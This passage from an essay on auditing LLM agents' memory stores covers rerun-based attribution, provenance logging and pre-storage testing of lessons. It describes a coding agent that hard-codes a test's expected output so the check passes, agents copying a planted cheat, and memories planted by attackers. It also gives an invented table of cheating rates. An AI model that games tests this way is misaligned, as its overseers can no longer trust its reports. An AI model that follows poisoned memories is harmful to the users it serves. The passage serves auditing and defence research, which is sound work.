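Random sampling barely weakens this argument, because each attempt draws its own random numbers and they carry nothing over from the last one. But the equation concerns probabilities, and two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the store, even when the random seed is fixed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that a model's outputs can vary with the load on the server, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch affects the arithmetic.

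Leftover files are a more serious problem. If a coding agent leaves a script or a cached result in its workspace, the next attempt can use it even though it is not in $M$. Some leftover state is hard to find. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem in AppWorld, where randomness and hidden state can keep a reconstructed run from matching the archived one.

An agent's behaviour can also change between attempts because its tools have changed, even when the stored text stays the same. A website may move a button, or a provider may update the model behind an unchanged name. If a developer replaces the program that computes text embeddings, the agent may retrieve different lessons from the same store.

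The argument also requires the auditor to read the whole store, $M$. ExpeL and G-Memory keep trajectories alongside their lessons, and the trajectories are much longer, so an auditor who reads only the lessons has skipped the longer part of $M$.

### Complete but hard to read

Even if all these premises hold, the equation shows only that the store determines the probabilities of the agent's next actions, not that a person can work out those probabilities by reading it. The text may affect the agent through its form or mere presence, as the success of meaningless filler suggests, or the agent may ignore it. The agent may also apply the text in a way its writer never intended, or copy a trajectory in the same prompt.

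Lee and colleagues give some idea of how often unintended application happens. Their judge traced 184 failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, but found the item itself wrong in only 70 of them. In 41 cases, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope, in 45 it misused a valid item, and in 28 it followed one item when the store held a better one. Someone checking the items for mistakes would have approved those behind 62% of these failures. The counts are rough because the judge relied on the agent's stated reasoning and, as the earlier reruns showed, may have attributed some chance failures to memory.

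*Hippo* (2026) describes a lesson that looks sound but may have misled an agent. The original task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was that there were none. The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and returned "N/A", although the correct answers named repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

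A later version of the system hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent then solved all three tasks in every attempt. Two things had changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The first lesson is true as written, but it leaves out how to find out whether any project exceeds the threshold, and a reader could easily miss that.

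### A harmless lesson beside a shortcut

The problem is worse when the store also holds trajectories. Suppose a coding agent can't get one test to pass, so it changes its program to return the expected value for that test's input. The evaluator accepts the program, and the system stores the run as a success. A model then draws a lesson from the run: "Run all the tests before submitting, and keep working until they pass."

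Later, the agent gets a new problem with a faulty test. It retrieves the lesson and the trajectory, and again writes code for that one input. An auditor who reads only the lesson sees ordinary good advice, and might conclude that the agent ignored it or took "until they pass" too literally. The trajectory suggests that the agent copied the method recorded there. Vaid's experiments make this plausible, since most agents copied a planted cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

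To find out, the auditor could rerun the task many times with each item present or absent. These invented results show the percentage of runs in which the agent cheats:

| | Trajectory in the prompt | Trajectory removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson in the prompt | 60 | 6 |
| Lesson removed | 35 | 5 |

The lesson by itself raises the cheating rate by only 1 percentage point. When the trajectory is also present, the lesson raises it by 25 points, perhaps because the lesson makes the agent more likely to keep going and the trajectory contains a way to finish. A developer who deleted only the lesson would still see cheating in 35% of runs.

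It is also hard to say how much of the cheating each item caused. Removing only the lesson from the full prompt reduces cheating by 25 points, and removing only the trajectory reduces it by 54. These effects total 79 points, but the two items together add only 55. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each item's effect over the possible orders of adding the items, which here means adding it first or second. This gives (1 + 25)/2, or 13 points, for the lesson and (30 + 54)/2, or 42, for the trajectory, which add up to 55.

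The number of combinations doubles with each retrieved item, so testing every combination of ten items takes 1,024 conditions. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agents' costs, notes that deleting single steps misses failures that occur only when two steps act together, and that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially in the worst case.

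### Four uses of the text

The stored text is most reliable as a log of what the agent wrote, though even that log can be incomplete. Many systems rewrite their memories, so the store may contain only the latest version. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which can remain after one round of summarizing and be gone by the third. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several memory systems and lists one that deletes the sources behind its stored items.

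A reader can also mistake where a stored sentence came from. In a demonstration of the tracing tool *LMLineage* (2026), an agent summarized a day's session into memory, and several sentences of the draft came from its standing instructions. A reader would have taken them for things the agent had learned that day. Someone may also have altered the log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found that the descriptions of the tracing systems report no protection against later changes to the records.

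A dated copy of the store is good evidence of what the agent could have read, especially for ruling things out. If a refund amount appears nowhere in that morning's copy, the agent didn't get it from memory. If the amount does appear, the auditor still needs a record of what retrieval put in the prompt.

Predicting which memories will affect an agent's behaviour is harder. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on memories that included some planted by attackers. At each decision, they continued the run from the same point with all the retrieved memories, and again with the suspected harmful content of one memory removed. They made this comparison three times for each memory and used the majority result to identify which memories changed the agent's next action or caused harm later in the run. They then gave strong models the task, the run so far and the memories' text,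 and asked them to pick out these memories.

The best of these models, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, found between 33% and 56% of the memories that mattered when it was allowed to flag 10% of the others. Random guessing would have found 10%. A much smaller model trained on the results of the reruns found between 48% and 73%. So reading the text helped, but training on what such texts had done to agents helped more. The test covered only harmful influence, and attackers may try to make their text look innocent, so the rates for ordinary lessons could be quite different.

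An agent's later behaviour should be easier to predict from a memory that holds a distinctive fact the agent needs, such as the refund amount, than from one that holds general advice, such as the harmless-looking lessons that made agents less safe.

The stored text is weakest as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, because explaining an action requires knowing what the agent would have done without the text. Wang and colleagues distinguish between records the software produces as it runs, relations someone infers later, and claims the agent makes about itself. They class an action's dependence on a memory as an inferred relation and conclude that no amount of extra logging can reveal it. They also distinguish causing an action from justifying it. For example, a false note that the lamp is on desk 2 may send the agent there without giving it a good reason to go. If the note is true, it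 may justify the trip even though the agent would have gone anyway.

### Records of retrieval and sources

The easiest improvement is to record which items entered the prompt at each step, and in what form and order. The log then shows that an item was in the agent's input, rather than only that the agent could have read it. Wang and colleagues recommend logging whole steps instead of individual words, and using the rest of the budget to make it possible to rerun those steps. Finer logs take more storage and expose more private data, and they still don't show what the agent depended on.

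A developer can also link each lesson to the run it came from. In WikiTrace, a memory built by Lee and colleagues, each lesson links to a summary of its source run and to the unedited run. The agent sees all the lessons and can open their sources, which it is told to do when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 90.2 with WikiTrace and 87.0 with the same lessons alone. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of previously solved tasks, down from 6.5%, and each task cost 1.17 times as much.

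Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to the sources, but part of it seems to have another cause. In the three simulated text worlds, the agent did 0.6 to 12.4 points better than with lessons alone even in runs where it never opened a source. The instructions to check the lessons may have made it more selective, since it reported using fewer of them. The study tested whether links help agents, and they might help a human auditor more or less. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a lesson can be false even if it has a link that lets readers check it.

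The agent in *Engram* (2026) tunes machine-learning models. It writes down why it expects a change to help before the trial runs and interprets the result afterwards, so the stated reason can't have been adjusted to fit the outcome. When a trial changed several settings at once, the system states the lesson only as a correlation.

### Reruns and tests before storage

Of these methods, only rerunning the agent with items removed directly measures its reliance on them. Hu and colleagues conclude from their experiments on skills that auditing influence requires such interventions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers an open-source tool that resamples one step of a run and measures how the outcomes shift. The paper checks the tool on artificial cases where the cause is known.

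Pan and colleagues found that rerunning the agent for each memory took roughly 20 times as long as getting an estimate from their trained model. The model added about 1.5 seconds per task, including the time to repair suspicious memories, which suggests that reruns would take about half a minute. That is too slow before every action but fast enough for an auditor investigating an incident afterwards.

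Reliable results require repetition. With four memories and three repetitions, Pan and colleagues needed 12 altered continuations at each decision, plus unaltered ones for comparison. Three repetitions gave better training data than one, and five gave no further gain, but three may still be too few to settle an individual case. If rerunning alone changed an action 20% of the time, at least two of the three pairs of altered and unaltered continuations would differ by chance in about 10% of cases. The method also removes one memory at a time, so it could miss joint effects like the one in the invented example.

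Some actions can't be rerun. For example, an auditor can't send a customer the same email twice and expect the same reply. *Cost-Utility Alignment* names open environments as the main obstacle to this kind of attribution. A saved copy of the environment helps only if it includes everything the agent could reach.

Developers can run a similar comparison before they store a lesson. In the system from *When Should Agents Remember?*, each candidate lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. The agent tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose overuse and 16 that the agent could already solve. In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 candidates. The rejected candidates included 101 that helped enough on their intended tasks but caused failures on 23% of the tasks designed to expose overuse. In total,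 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers left out the overuse tasks.

Testing a candidate lesson on forty tasks, with and without it, takes at least 80 runs, and the system may propose three candidates after every episode. The tests can also miss rare harm. A lesson that causes failures on 10% of the tasks it doesn't suit has a 19% chance of causing none in 16 such tasks ($0.9^{16}$).

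Other systems use smaller tests. *UpliftMem* (2026) tries each new memory by itself on the task it came from, so it can't detect harm on other tasks. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without the memory in three invented situations, including one where using it would be a mistake. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) keeps the history and the other memories the same and measures how one hint changes the probabilities of the agent's next actions. These tests provide some evidence that a stored lesson has an effect, but the lesson may work for a reason other than the one it states. To rule that out, the tests would need to compare the lesson with placebo text as well as with no memory.

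A system that discards its written guidance after each task, as Anti-Persistence does, leaves fewer lessons to audit. But an auditor can explain the system's past behaviour only if it keeps a separate log of that guidance.

Much of the group behind the skill experiments had earlier called for records of this kind as a basis for legal and moral responsibility. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that records should make each party's contribution measurable and traceable, and should allow someone to intervene before harm occurs. They define a party's contribution to a harm as how much less likely the harm would have been without that party's decisions, with the rest of the run unchanged. They call this a theoretical anchor, which researchers can only approximate from traces, reruns and ablations. Their preliminary experiments show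 that a program can often predict from the early steps of a run that the run is likely to fail, but a warning sign such as repeated clicking needn't be the cause of the failure. They answer the objection that such records would slow deployment by arguing that a lack of trust is what holds agents back, and they cite research on self-driving cars in support. They leave open how much the records would cost.

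### Leads for an auditor

A defender of readable memory can reply that an auditor only needs a good place to start looking, even if the memory doesn't perfectly explain the agent's behaviour. A false note about the lamp is worth correcting whether or not the agent has followed it yet, and an auditor can find it by reading the memory once, without rerunning the agent.

Pan and colleagues' results partly support this reply. In one of their tests, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories mattered. At the setting described above, Claude Opus 5 would flag about 112 of the 1,000, including 16 of those 41. An auditor who reran only the flagged memories would find that about one in seven mattered, compared with one in 24 if they chose memories at random.

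The other 25 would be among the 888 memories that looked harmless. The auditor can therefore use suspicious text to decide which memories to investigate, but can't clear a memory just because its text looks harmless. The auditor could also rerun a random 100 of the unflagged memories, which would turn up about three that mattered and give a rough estimate of how many the auditor had missed by reading alone.
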